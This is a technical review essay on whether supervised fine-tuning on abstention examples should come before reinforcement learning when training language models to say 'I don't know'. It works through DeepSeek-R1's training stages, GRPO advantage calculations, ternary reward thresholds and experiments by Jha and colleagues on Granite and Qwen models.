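# Seeding abstention with supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning

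## Abstention, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning: the terms of the question

A language model abstains when it declines to answer because the information in the question, or the model's own knowledge, does not support an answer. The two main ways to train abstention are supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from written examples of abstaining, and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out replies and is rewarded for good ones. To teach reasoning, the Chinese company DeepSeek first trained a model on some thousands of worked examples and then used reinforcement learning, as it reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Researchers disagree about whether abstention also needs to be taught with examples before reinforcement learning.

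In one competition problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard, beginning with 1, and erases one of them. The remaining numbers average 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. The answer is 7, because the numbers from 1 to 69 without 7 have exactly that average. Without the words "beginning with 1", the problem has four possible answers, because 10 to 61 without 40, 18 to 52 without 21, and 27 to 44 without 37 also have that average. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) shows that, after ordinary reinforcement learning on maths, a model given this shortened problem assumed, with no basis in the text, that the board had held 18 numbers, and answered 37.

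A second reply is a bare "I don't know", which is correct but not very useful. A third declines to answer and adds that the problem doesn't give the first number on the board, so the person asking can fix the question. After retraining with some unanswerable problems included, the same model came close to this third reply. Its output listed the first number and the length of the list as unknown, and its final answer was "I don't know". It also included the claim that infinitely many lists would fit, when only four do, so an abstention can be right even when the reason given for it is wrong. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) scores the abstention and the explanation separately. On an unanswerable question, the reward is 0.3 for abstaining and a further 0.7 if a small checking model accepts the explanation of what is missing.

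### Two reasons to abstain

Nobody can solve the blackboard problem. Other questions, such as where a minor composer was born, have answers that a particular model happens to lack. In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) treat recognising one's own limits and recognising whether the given information settles the question as two separate dimensions of honesty, and they criticise existing benchmarks for often conflating them. Their test isolates the second with puzzles about restaurant prices, in which each sentence links the prices of two dishes. They delete one link on the path to the dish in question, so no amount of knowledge or skill can recover its price.

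The boundary is less clear in other work. Shi and colleagues and Liang and colleagues both use the SelfAware benchmark, which includes a question about where all aliens are located. That question has no missing premise, but nobody knows the answer. Liang and colleagues count such questions as unanswerable, along with those that have missing conditions or false premises. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) work with models that search Wikipedia before replying. In that setting, the answer may exist, and may even be on a page somewhere, but the search fails to find it.

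The distinction matters when preparing examples of abstention because the labels for the two kinds of question come from different sources. If a question has a missing premise, its label depends only on the question, so it is the same for every model. Shi and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini to rewrite solvable competition problems in five ways, including deleting a key condition, making one vague, and removing the question. These labels can still be wrong. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the rewrites by hand and found about 87% of them sound.

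Labels that mark gaps in a model's knowledge have to come from the model itself. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) samples 256 replies to each training question and marks the question as outside the model's knowledge only if all 256 are wrong. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser test in one version of its training data, where "I don't know" replaces the answer to every question that the starting model got wrong. In another version, it replaces 30% of the answers at random, so the label reflects neither the question nor the model. Labels taken from a model also go out of date, because further training changes which questions it can answer. Findings about one kind of label therefore may not apply to another.

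### Imitation and reward

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given replies. For a question $x$ and a target reply $y^*$, it adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to raise the average log-probability of each successive token (a word or piece of a word) in the target:

$$\frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta\left(y^*_t \mid x,\, y^*_{<t}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns to the token. If the target is "I don't know", training makes that phrase more likely after similar questions, even those the model could have answered. The method does not show the model bad replies for contrast.

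In reinforcement learning, the model samples replies, each reply is scored, and training raises the probability of those that scored well. In the work covered here, the score is mostly a checkable reward, meaning that a program compares the final answer with a reference or runs submitted code against tests. An abstention in a fixed form is as easy to check as a number. No one has to write example solutions, but the method can only strengthen what the model already produces at least occasionally.

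Both kinds of training start from a checkpoint, a saved state of a model. A base model has learned only to predict text. An instruct model has been trained further to follow instructions, and a distilled model has learned to imitate the output of a stronger one, often including its long written reasoning. Shi and colleagues trained two base and two instruct models, while Jha and colleagues used only instruct models. Here, "reinforcement learning alone" means that no fine-tuning examples come between the checkpoint and reinforcement learning. The model has still learned by imitation before the checkpoint. An instruct model may well have been trained on polite refusals, and a base model has at least been trained on text in which people admit ignorance.

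### How a group of replies becomes an update

Most of these studies use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the reinforcement learning method behind DeepSeek-R1. For each question the model samples a group of $G$ replies: DeepSeek used 16, Jha and colleagues 8, Liu and colleagues 5. Each reply $i$ earns a reward $r_i$, and its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

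The update makes a reply more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the size of the advantage determines how strong the update is. A cap on the size of each step and a small penalty for drifting from a reference model keep the model from changing too fast.

If all the replies in a group earn the same reward, every numerator and the standard deviation are zero, and implementations set the advantage to zero. The model then learns nothing from the question, however bad the replies were. The drift penalty still applies, but it contains no information about which replies are right or wrong. After eight wrong answers to the blackboard problem, the model is as likely to invent a number as before. This problem is specific to methods that compare replies within a group. Shi and colleagues used an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, which Liu and colleagues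 say does not have this problem.

The reward for abstaining depends on the scoring scheme. A binary reward gives 1 for the right reply and 0 for anything else. Researchers who know which questions are unanswerable can define "I don't know" as the right reply to those, as Shi and colleagues do, and a binary reward then favours abstention on them. Without such labels, an abstention scores 0, the same as a wrong answer. A ternary reward gives separate values to correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers, and doesn't require a list of unanswerable questions.

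Wei and colleagues illustrate the difference between binary and ternary rewards with a group of two replies, one abstention and one false answer. Under their binary reward, both replies receive −1, so both advantages are zero. Under their ternary reward of +1, 0 and −1, the abstention receives 0 and the false answer −1. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation 0.5, so the advantages are +1 for the abstention and −1 for the false answer, and the update moves the model towards abstaining.

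### When answering pays

A ternary reward also implies a level of confidence at which a model should stop guessing. Suppose a correct answer earns +1, an abstention $r$ and a wrong answer −1, and suppose the model's answer would be correct with probability $p$. Answering then earns on average

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot(-1) = 2p - 1$$

while abstaining earns $r$ for certain. Answering pays when $2p - 1 > r$, that is, when

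$$p > \frac{1+r}{2}$$

Jha and colleagues identify $r = -0.25$ to $r = 0.3$ as the useful range. At −0.25 a model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 0.375, and at 0.3 only when it is above 0.65. Their results at $r = -0.5$ are consistent with the formula. The threshold there is 0.25, which is the chance of guessing right on the four-option medical exam questions they used, so a blind guess earns the same reward on average as abstaining. Both models they trained at that value with reinforcement learning alone stopped abstaining entirely.

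The same scheme covers unanswerable questions. Any definite answer to one is wrong, so $p = 0$ for every model, and abstaining is better for any $r$ above −1.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) credits the rule to a 1970 paper by Chow. Other studies express it with different reward values. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, fix the abstention reward at 0 and raise the penalty for errors instead. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) also scales down the reward for correct answers. Adding the same constant to all three values, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change the threshold.

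| Scoring | Correct | Abstention | Wrong | Answer when $p$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Jha and colleagues, lower setting | 1 | −0.25 | −1 | 0.375 |
| Jha and colleagues, higher setting | 1 | 0.3 | −1 | 0.65 |
| Zhang and colleagues, fixed-reward runs | 1 | $r$ | 0 | $r$ |
| He and colleagues, target $t$ | 1 | 0 | $-t/(1-t)$ | $t$ |
| *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, target $t$ | $1-t$ | 0 | $-t$ | $t$ |

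The threshold describes an ideal learner, and there are two reasons to expect real models to miss it. First, $p$ is the true chance of being right, and a reward gives the model a reason to act on that chance but doesn't ensure that the model can estimate it. Second, when a group contains only abstentions and wrong answers, GRPO's advantages depend on the proportions of each and not on the size of the gap between their rewards, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the gap. In a group with one abstention and seven wrong answers, the abstention gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each wrong answer about −0.38, whether $r$ is −0.9 or +0.9. *KARL* (2026), a study of factual question answering, reports that groups made up of wrong answers and abstentions dominate what a model learns about abstaining, and that in such groups any abstention reward above the wrong-answer reward pushes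 the model towards abstaining.

He and colleagues tested how much this matters by putting the desired threshold in the prompt and varying it during training. Under standard GRPO, the model's abstention rate barely changed with the threshold. When they removed the division by the standard deviation and also limited the largest penalties, a 4-billion-parameter model abstained on about 19% of questions at a threshold of 0.1 and about 49% at 0.9. A reward's nominal threshold is therefore a poor guide to how a GRPO-trained model will behave, and two runs with different values of $r$ may differ less than the formula suggests, or in a different way.

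### The comparison at issue

The comparison is between two reinforcement learning runs with the same reward, prompt and training questions. The first starts directly from a checkpoint, and the second starts from the same checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning on examples, some of which abstain. The question is whether the second model abstains more reliably on questions that call for it, without more false refusals, meaning abstentions on questions it could have answered.

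Few published comparisons hold all of this fixed. Jha and colleagues do so for one small IBM model on the medical questions, where the seeded and unseeded runs all use $r = -0.25$. For the larger Qwen model, from Alibaba, their main comparison is between an unseeded run at $r = 0.3$ and a seeded one at $r = 0.1$. The nominal thresholds are 0.65 and 0.55, so the unseeded model had more reason to abstain, apart from any effect of the seeding examples. Comparisons also need to account for the prompt. Shi and colleagues append to every question an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model does not know the answer, which gives even an unseeded model a cue to abstain.

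"Cold start" has more than one meaning in this literature. DeepSeek uses "cold-start data" to mean the worked examples that come before reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues and Liang and colleagues follow that usage, and Zhang and colleagues contrast "cold-start RL", which follows fine-tuning, with RL "from scratch", which skips it. In *Mem-π* (2026), on memory for AI agents, "cold-start exploration" means the early trial and error of reinforcement learning itself, which is slow if the model begins with almost no tendency to abstain.

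"Seed examples" is a safer name for the replies used in supervised fine-tuning just before reinforcement learning, as long as one also says what they contain. Liang and colleagues' seed examples include abstentions. Zhang and colleagues used 5,000 examples for their cold start that show how to search and reason over the results, and tested adding refusals as a separate condition. A benefit from examples without refusals would show that a more capable starting model learns to abstain more easily, which is different from showing that it must first see examples of abstention.

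## What DeepSeek-R1 used its starting examples for

DeepSeek trained two reasoning models from the same base model. R1-Zero started with reinforcement learning, while R1 started with worked examples. DeepSeek added these examples mainly to make the model's reasoning readable, and it kept only those that ended in a correct answer.

### R1-Zero: reinforcement learning from the base model

The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of the work published in *Nature*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave the model problems with checkable answers. They used a short template that asked for reasoning and then an answer, each inside its own tags, and deliberately left out advice on how to reason. They rewarded correct answers and proper use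 of the tags. They skipped supervised fine-tuning because they hypothesized that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model could discover.

On the 2024 AIME, a US high-school mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its replies grew much longer, and it increasingly went back over earlier steps or tried another approach. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the frequency of ten reflective words, including "mistake", "verify" and "check", rose five- to sevenfold during training. The word "wait" hardly appeared early on, appeared occasionally between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

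R1-Zero's output was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of reasoning. The model was weak at writing and open-ended questions, which its training had not covered.

### The four stages of R1

DeepSeek then built R1 in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on thousands of long reasoning examples.
2. It applied reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
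3. It sampled replies from the resulting model, kept the correct ones, and fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base afresh on about 600,000 of these reasoning examples and 200,000 examples of other kinds.
4. It applied reinforcement learning again, on reasoning problems and general requests together.

The third stage started again from the base model instead of continuing from the checkpoint trained on the starting examples. Those examples therefore influenced R1 only through the replies that the second-stage model wrote.

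The starting examples came largely from R1-Zero. DeepSeek sampled several R1-Zero solutions to each of thousands of problems and discarded those with wrong answers, repetition or mixed languages. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style. A language model then rewrote more of it, using their versions as a guide, and people checked the results.

### Why DeepSeek wanted starting examples

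In the first version of *DeepSeek-R1*, from January 2025, DeepSeek said it used starting examples partly to avoid an unstable early phase when reinforcement learning begins from a base model. Yet the same version describes R1-Zero's improvement as steady. In an appendix to the 2026 version, DeepSeek calls the motivation "primarily product-driven". Users found reasoning more engaging when it read like a person's first-person thoughts, and they wanted it in one language. DeepSeek adds that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

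The starting examples did not fix language mixing on their own. DeepSeek tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same starting data. Without a language reward, the model's language became steadily less consistent during reinforcement learning. With the reward, its language stayed consistent, but its coding was slightly worse. A habit learned from examples can therefore fade during reinforcement learning if the reward doesn't support it, and there is no obvious reason abstention would be different.

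Guo and colleagues also published R1's scores after each training stage. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad, LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, and SimpleQA contains short factual questions.

| Benchmark (%) | R1-Zero | R1 after starting examples | After first RL | After second fine-tuning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
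| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| SimpleQA | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |

The first two columns compare R1-Zero, which had finished reinforcement learning, with a model that had been trained on the starting examples but had not begun it. Guo and colleagues attribute the second model's lower mathematics scores to the small number of starting examples, but the missing reinforcement learning also separates the two models. Training on a few thousand examples raised the base model's AIME accuracy from 15.6% to 59.0%, about 70% of the gain that R1-Zero made through reinforcement learning.

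Comparing R1-Zero with R1 after its first round of reinforcement learning is a fairer test of what the starting examples did for that training. The seeded model was much better at following instructions and better at programming, but somewhat worse on AIME and much worse on CNMO. The comparison is still loose, because the seeded model was also trained with the language reward, and all of R1's training took about 41,000 GPU-hours, compared with 101,000 for R1-Zero. The results support DeepSeek's stated purpose of making a more usable model, but they don't show that starting examples made reinforcement learning better at finding correct answers.

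### What happened to replies without an answer

DeepSeek used a binary reward for mathematics problems, so an abstention received the same reward as a wrong answer. If 4 of the 16 replies to a problem are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, ignoring the reward for using the tags. Each correct reply then has an advantage of about +1.73, and each abstention or wrong answer has one of about −0.58. If no reply is correct, every advantage is zero. Training therefore discouraged abstention on problems the model could sometimes solve and did not encourage it on problems the model could never solve. An abstention would be rewarded only on a multiple-choice question whose correct option was "cannot be determined".

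The filters on the fine-tuning data had a similar effect. To enter the starting set, a reply needed a correct final answer and a readable format. For the second round of fine-tuning, DeepSeek again sampled several replies to each reasoning problem and kept "only the correct ones". Its detailed count lists 395,285 examples in mathematics, 211,129 in code, and about 20,000 in science and logic. If the model admitted that it could not solve a hard problem, the filter removed that reply along with the wrong answers. R1 learned from more than 600,000 reasoning examples in which the problem had an answer and the reply gave it. Training on such examples may itself teach a model always to answer.

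The other 178,000 or so examples could have included abstentions, because an accurate reply to a factual question can be that the model doesn't know. These examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and questions about the model itself, and they included part of the fine-tuning data from an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.

The last stage of reinforcement learning could also reward asking for clarification, which is closely related to abstention. For general requests, DeepSeek used reward models trained on ranked replies. Under its judging prompt, when a request is ambiguous, it is better to "ask for clarifications or more information from the user" than to answer on assumptions. But this preference came from a learned judge of helpfulness for general requests, and a request for the missing number still counted as a failure under the mathematics reward.

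None of the benchmarks in the stage-by-stage results tests whether a model declines an unanswerable question. SimpleQA comes closest, but the published figure is only the share of correct answers, so the drop from 30.3% to 17.8% could come from more false answers, more abstentions or both.

### How far the analogy with abstention goes

R1-Zero shows that a behaviour can become more common without examples if the model already produces it occasionally and it increases the reward. Reflection increased the reward indirectly, because a model that catches its own mistake is more likely to finish with the right answer. Abstaining can never match a reference number, so it increases the reward only if researchers change how the reward is calculated.

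Reflection was also present from the start. DeepSeek notes that the base model's training text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and therefore many traces of reasoning. It says this let the model generate plausible solutions from which reinforcement learning could select. Some web pages in that text also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero may have been repeating habits learned from them. To check this, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning alone to train Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before OpenAI's first reasoning model. It scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the instruct version. Copying from reasoning models is therefore an unlikely explanation. But people also write "wait, that's wrong" in ordinary text, so the experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning can create a behaviour that was absent from the training text.

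Model size complicates the comparison further. In DeepSeek's early attempts, reinforcement learning alone failed on two models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which repeated themselves as their replies grew longer. DeepSeek saw substantial gains only with models of 32 billion parameters or more, and most experiments on abstention use smaller models than that. However, the failures involved long chains of reasoning, and an abstention may take only a few words. The success with Qwen2-Math-7B suggests that a base model's training matters as well as its size.

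DeepSeek found that imitating a much stronger model worked better than reinforcement learning alone, even at 32 billion parameters. A Qwen model of that size scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning alone, and 72.6% after fine-tuning on the 800,000 examples DeepSeek had assembled for R1. The fine-tuned model had no reinforcement learning afterwards, so the comparison is weak evidence about using a small set of examples to prepare a model for reinforcement learning.

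DeepSeek considers fine-tuning crucial for tasks such as creative writing, where a reliable reward is hard to define, and reinforcement learning better for tasks where a program can check the result. A program can check whether a model gives a fixed "I don't know" in reply to a problem with a deleted number. An explanation of what is missing is harder to score, so Liang and colleagues needed a separate model to judge it. DeepSeek's reasoning therefore supports using examples more strongly for teaching the explanation than for teaching the decision to abstain.

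R1's starting examples existed because R1-Zero had already learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. The closest equivalent for abstention would be to train one model with a reward for abstaining, collect and clean up its best abstentions, and fine-tune a fresh model on them. This makes good behaviour easier to read and reproduce, but it can't help if the first model never abstains.

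### How long to fine-tune before reinforcement learning

DeepSeek trained on thousands of starting examples, going through them two or three times. *Towards Revealing the Effectiveness of Small-Scale Fine-Tuning in R1-Style Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses at most 1,000, on the assumption that so few add almost no knowledge compared with pre-training. Any improvement should then come mainly from drawing out an ability the model already has. The paper describes the principle for choosing examples at this stage as still unclear.

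Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT*, found that stopping fine-tuning at the checkpoint with the highest test score often does not produce the best model after reinforcement learning. They attribute this to "distributional forgetting", in which the model drifts too far from the base model's range of outputs. The drift can happen before the usual signs of overfitting appear, so the test score may still be rising while the model becomes a worse starting point for reinforcement learning.

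Variety probably matters because GRPO compares the rewards of several replies to the same problem. A checkpoint that solved 60% of the training problems every time and the rest never would learn nothing more, because all its replies to any one problem would earn the same reward. A checkpoint that solved every problem half the time would score only 50%, but it would have far more to learn from, since more than 99% of its groups of eight replies would contain both right and wrong answers.

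Li and colleagues therefore recommend stopping when the model's outputs are most diverse. They measure diversity by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many next tokens, and by self-BLEU, which is low when its replies to the same prompt share little wording. On mathematical reasoning benchmarks, checkpoints at peak diversity consistently performed better after reinforcement learning than checkpoints chosen by score. The researchers also propose a training loss, Adaptive Early-Stop Loss, that adjusts fine-tuning for individual tokens and short stretches of text so that the model learns new patterns while keeping more of its original distribution. This improved results further.

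Their experiments concern mathematics, and general diversity may be the wrong measure for abstention, since a model can phrase its solutions in many ways and still never decline to answer. The variation that matters is between answering and abstaining on the same question. Too much fine-tuning on abstentions could remove that variation by making the model abstain almost every time. If a model abstained 99% of the time on a set of answerable questions, about 92% of its groups of eight responses would be all abstentions, and reinforcement learning would have little chance to correct the false refusals.

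In *Pangu Embedded* (2025), Huawei's Pangu Team took a different approach to forgetting. Before reinforcement learning, the team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in several rounds on a stronger model's solutions. After each round, they averaged the changes in several late checkpoints, scaled the average, and added it to the previous round's model. This keeps each new model close to the last one, somewhat as the drift penalty does in reinforcement learning.

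The team also matched the examples to what the model could do. They sampled $k$ replies to each problem and defined its difficulty as the share that were wrong:

$$C = 1 - \frac{\text{number of correct replies}}{k}$$

They then selected problems at random, favoring those with a difficulty slightly below 0.5. In a preliminary test, a balanced mix of easy and hard examples scored 50.42% on AIME 2024, compared with 45.42% for a mostly easy set, 48.75% for a mostly hard one and 43.33% for all the data. The gap between the balanced and hard sets is only about half a problem on a 30-problem test, but the lower score for all the data is further evidence that more fine-tuning data is not always better.

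Like DeepSeek, the Pangu Team verified the solutions, and they favoured the shortest correct one. A problem that the smaller model always got wrong had a difficulty of 1, the furthest possible from the preferred level, so it was the least likely to be selected. If it was selected, it came with the stronger model's answer. The examples therefore either left out the problems that gave the smaller model most reason to admit ignorance or included confident solutions to them.

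## The case for seeding: an answer never sampled is never rewarded

Reinforcement learning works on replies that the model produces. If the model never abstains in those replies, a reward for abstaining has no effect, however large it is. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* that reinforcement learning "can only amplify behaviors that appear in successful trajectories". Supervised fine-tuning avoids this limit because the researcher supplies the examples of abstention. On this view, a model that almost never abstains should first learn from examples how to abstain, so that reinforcement learning has abstentions to reward.

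### How often a group contains an abstention

Suppose each reply to a question abstains with probability $p$, independently of the others. A group of $G$ replies then contains at least one abstention with probability

$$1-(1-p)^G$$

With groups of eight, the chance that a group contains at least one abstention is about 0.24% at $p = 0.0003$, 15% at $p = 0.02$ and 83% at $p = 0.2$. Jha and colleagues report the lowest of these rates for IBM's Granite model on open-ended maths before training. They trained on about 8,000 questions, so at that rate one pass through the data would produce about 64,000 replies, including about 19 abstentions.

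GRPO reinforces a rewarded reply most strongly when it is rare. In a group of eight, a single rewarded abstention has an advantage of about +2.65, compared with about +1.73 each for two and +1 each for four. But almost every group contains no abstentions, so GRPO has none to reinforce.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derive the average effect for a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Applied to abstention, their formula for the expected push from one group is

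$$(G-1)\,p\,(1-p)\,(\mu_{\text{abstain}}-\mu_{\text{answer}})$$

where $\mu$ is the average reward for each kind of reply. With the rewards held fixed, the push at $p = 0.02$ is about 65 times the push at $p = 0.0003$, and at $p = 0.2$ it is more than 500 times as large. A model that starts near zero therefore spends most of its training barely moving.

Sampling more replies helps, but at a high price. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* gives the expected number of samples needed before a set contains both of two possible outcomes:

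$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)}-1$$

*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) applies the formula to success and failure, but it also works for abstaining and answering. It gives about 5 replies at $p = 0.2$, 50 at $p = 0.02$ and 3,300 at $p = 0.0003$. *DAPO* (2025), which introduced a variant of GRPO, uses less compute by dropping questions whose replies are all correct or all incorrect. This keeps useless groups out of the update but doesn't produce abstentions. If a model invents an answer to an unanswerable question in all eight replies, the filter removes the question.

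Fine-tuning can quickly raise the starting abstention rate. If the rate rises from 0.03% to 20%, the share of groups with at least one abstention rises from about 1 in 400 to 5 in 6.

### Evidence from reasoning

The best controlled support for the general argument comes from Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Gandhi and colleagues trained two base models of about the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with the same reinforcement learning. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Before training, Qwen already checked its work and abandoned failing approaches much more often than Llama did.

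The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on examples of these habits before reinforcement learning, and it matched Qwen. Examples with wrong final answers worked just as well, as long as they showed the habits. Examples with empty or meaningless reasoning left Llama at about 30–35%. The benefit therefore came from the habits rather than from correct answers or extra length. Examples of abstention might work the same way, although abstaining, unlike checking its work, doesn't help a model reach the right answer.

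Other studies measure how far reinforcement learning moves a model from its starting point. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, sampled up to thousands of replies per question before and after reinforcement learning. After training, one 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 48 questions that it had never solved before, but no longer solved 175 that it had. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) similarly concludes that trained models use reasoning paths already present in the base model's output. Wu and colleagues also trained one base model separately with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the same maths data. Supervised fine-tuning maintained or increased the number of questions the model could solve on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four.

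*Sparse but Critical* (2026) examines the token positions where reinforcement learning substantially changed a model's predictions. At these positions, only about 5% of the tokens the trained model preferred had a probability below 0.01 before training, and under another training recipe almost none did.

These results make a jump from near zero unlikely, but they don't rule it out. As Wu and colleagues point out, a language model gives every possible reply some probability, so whether a reply is ever sampled depends on the number of samples. An abstention is also much simpler than a new solution to a hard problem. A model that already writes "I don't know" in other contexts may only need to use the phrase in a new context.

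### Three ways of training Granite and Qwen

Jha and colleagues tested the argument on abstention. They used Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct and Qwen-3-4B-Instruct with a ternary reward, on medical exam questions from MedMCQA and open-ended competition problems from Hendrycks MATH. They prompted the models to answer only if certain.

The study compared reinforcement learning alone with reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on one of two sets of labels. One set replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know", and the other replaced the answer to every question the starting model got wrong.

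The labels based on wrong answers come from *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023). They had a model answer each training question and split the questions by whether its answer was correct. In their main method, the training example keeps the correct answer and adds a statement that the model is sure or unsure. A variant replaces the answer with an expression of uncertainty, which is closer to what Jha and colleagues did.

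Both forms are now called R-Tuning. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) uses the original form, while *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes the targets as refusals such as "I don't know". The difference matters because only the original form still teaches the model the answers it missed.

R-Tuning also shows that fine-tuning can produce abstention without reinforcement learning. Zhang, Diao and colleagues raised refusal rates on the SelfAware benchmark's unanswerable questions from 17–28% to 91–97% across three models.

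On MATH, Jha and colleagues tested only Granite. The last column below divides the correct answers by all the questions the model answered.

| Training on MATH | Abstention reward | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) | Correct when answering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, no option to abstain | – | 49.6 | 50.4 | – | 50 |
| None, option to abstain | – | 46.0 | 54.0 | 0.03 | 46 |
| RL alone | −0.25 | 66.0 | 34.0 | 0.0 | 66 |
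| Random labels, then RL | −0.5 | 35.0 | 26.0 | 39.0 | 57 |
| Wrong-answer labels, then RL | −0.95 | 25.2 | 69.4 | 5.4 | 27 |
| Wrong-answer labels, then RL | −0.5 | 21.3 | 33.7 | 44.4 | 39 |
| Wrong-answer labels, then RL | −0.25 | 8.6 | 10.1 | 81.2 | 46 |
| Wrong-answer labels, then RL | 0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 96.1 | 49 |

In the study's main comparison, Granite abstained on none of the test problems after reinforcement learning alone, compared with 39% and 44% after the two kinds of seeding. Jha and colleagues attribute the lack of abstention to insufficient exploration, because the model said "I don't know" too rarely for reinforcement learning to strengthen that response. The sampling calculation predicts this result.

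### Abstaining more and answering worse

The seeded models abstained more, but they were less reliable when they answered. The unseeded model was right on 66% of the problems it answered, compared with 57% for the model seeded with random labels and 39% for the one seeded with wrong-answer labels. If a model abstains on the problems it would get wrong, its accuracy on the rest should rise.

Compared with the untrained model, random labels halved the number of wrong answers and lowered accuracy by only about 10 points, according to Jha and colleagues. But reinforcement learning alone cut wrong answers from 54% to 34% and raised accuracy by 20 points. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, random labels cut wrong answers by another 8 points but lowered accuracy by 31 points. Against the same baseline, wrong-answer labels lowered accuracy by 45 points and left the share of wrong answers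 almost unchanged.

The study scores a correct answer 1 and a wrong one −1, which gives the unseeded model an average of 0.32. The model trained on random labels would match that average only if each abstention scored 0.59, and the model trained on wrong-answer labels would match it only if each abstention scored 1, the same as a correct answer.

Jha and colleagues think the wrong-answer labels did worse because the model answered "I don't know" about 60% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with about 30% for random labels, and reinforcement learning could not undo the damage. They suggest limiting abstentions to 20–30% of examples when labels depend on wrong answers, and perhaps 10–20% for random labels.

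Their other runs suggest that abstention could be undone. With an abstention reward of −0.95, the model trained on wrong-answer labels abstained on only 5.4% of MATH problems. But its accuracy did not recover. It was right on just 27% of the problems it answered, down from 46% before any training. Later seeding studies should therefore report the model's accuracy after fine-tuning as well as how often it abstains.

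### Rarity or reward

In the main MATH comparison, the abstention reward was −0.25 for the unseeded runs and −0.5 for the seeded ones. The lower reward made abstaining less attractive, so it can't explain why the seeded models abstained more. But at −0.25, abstaining earns more than answering only if the chance of a correct answer is below 37.5%. Granite's accuracy rose from 46% to 66%, so answering was the better choice on average throughout training, and abstaining could have earned more only on the harder problems. Jha and colleagues ran no unseeded MATH training at any other reward, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the reward from that of rarely sampling abstentions, as each could lead a model not to abstain.

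The medical questions help separate them. In these questions, "I don't know" was a fifth option, and both models chose it about 7% of the time before training. Each cell below gives the percentage of questions the model abstained on, followed by its accuracy on the rest.

| Training on MedMCQA | Before | Reward −0.5 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite, RL alone | 6.6 / 48 | 0 / 49 | 7 / 50 | 78 / 71 | – | 100 / – |
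| Granite, random labels first | 6.6 / 48 | 3 / 40 | 21 / 49 | 73 / 48 | – | – |
| Granite, wrong-answer labels first | 6.6 / 48 | 4 / 51 | 8 / 51 | 7 / 51 | 5 / 48 | – |
| Qwen, RL alone | 7.3 / 71 | 0 / 61 | 6.5 / 64 | 16 / 67 | – | 41 / 82 |
| Qwen, random labels first | 7.3 / 71 | – | – | – | 21 / 65 | – |

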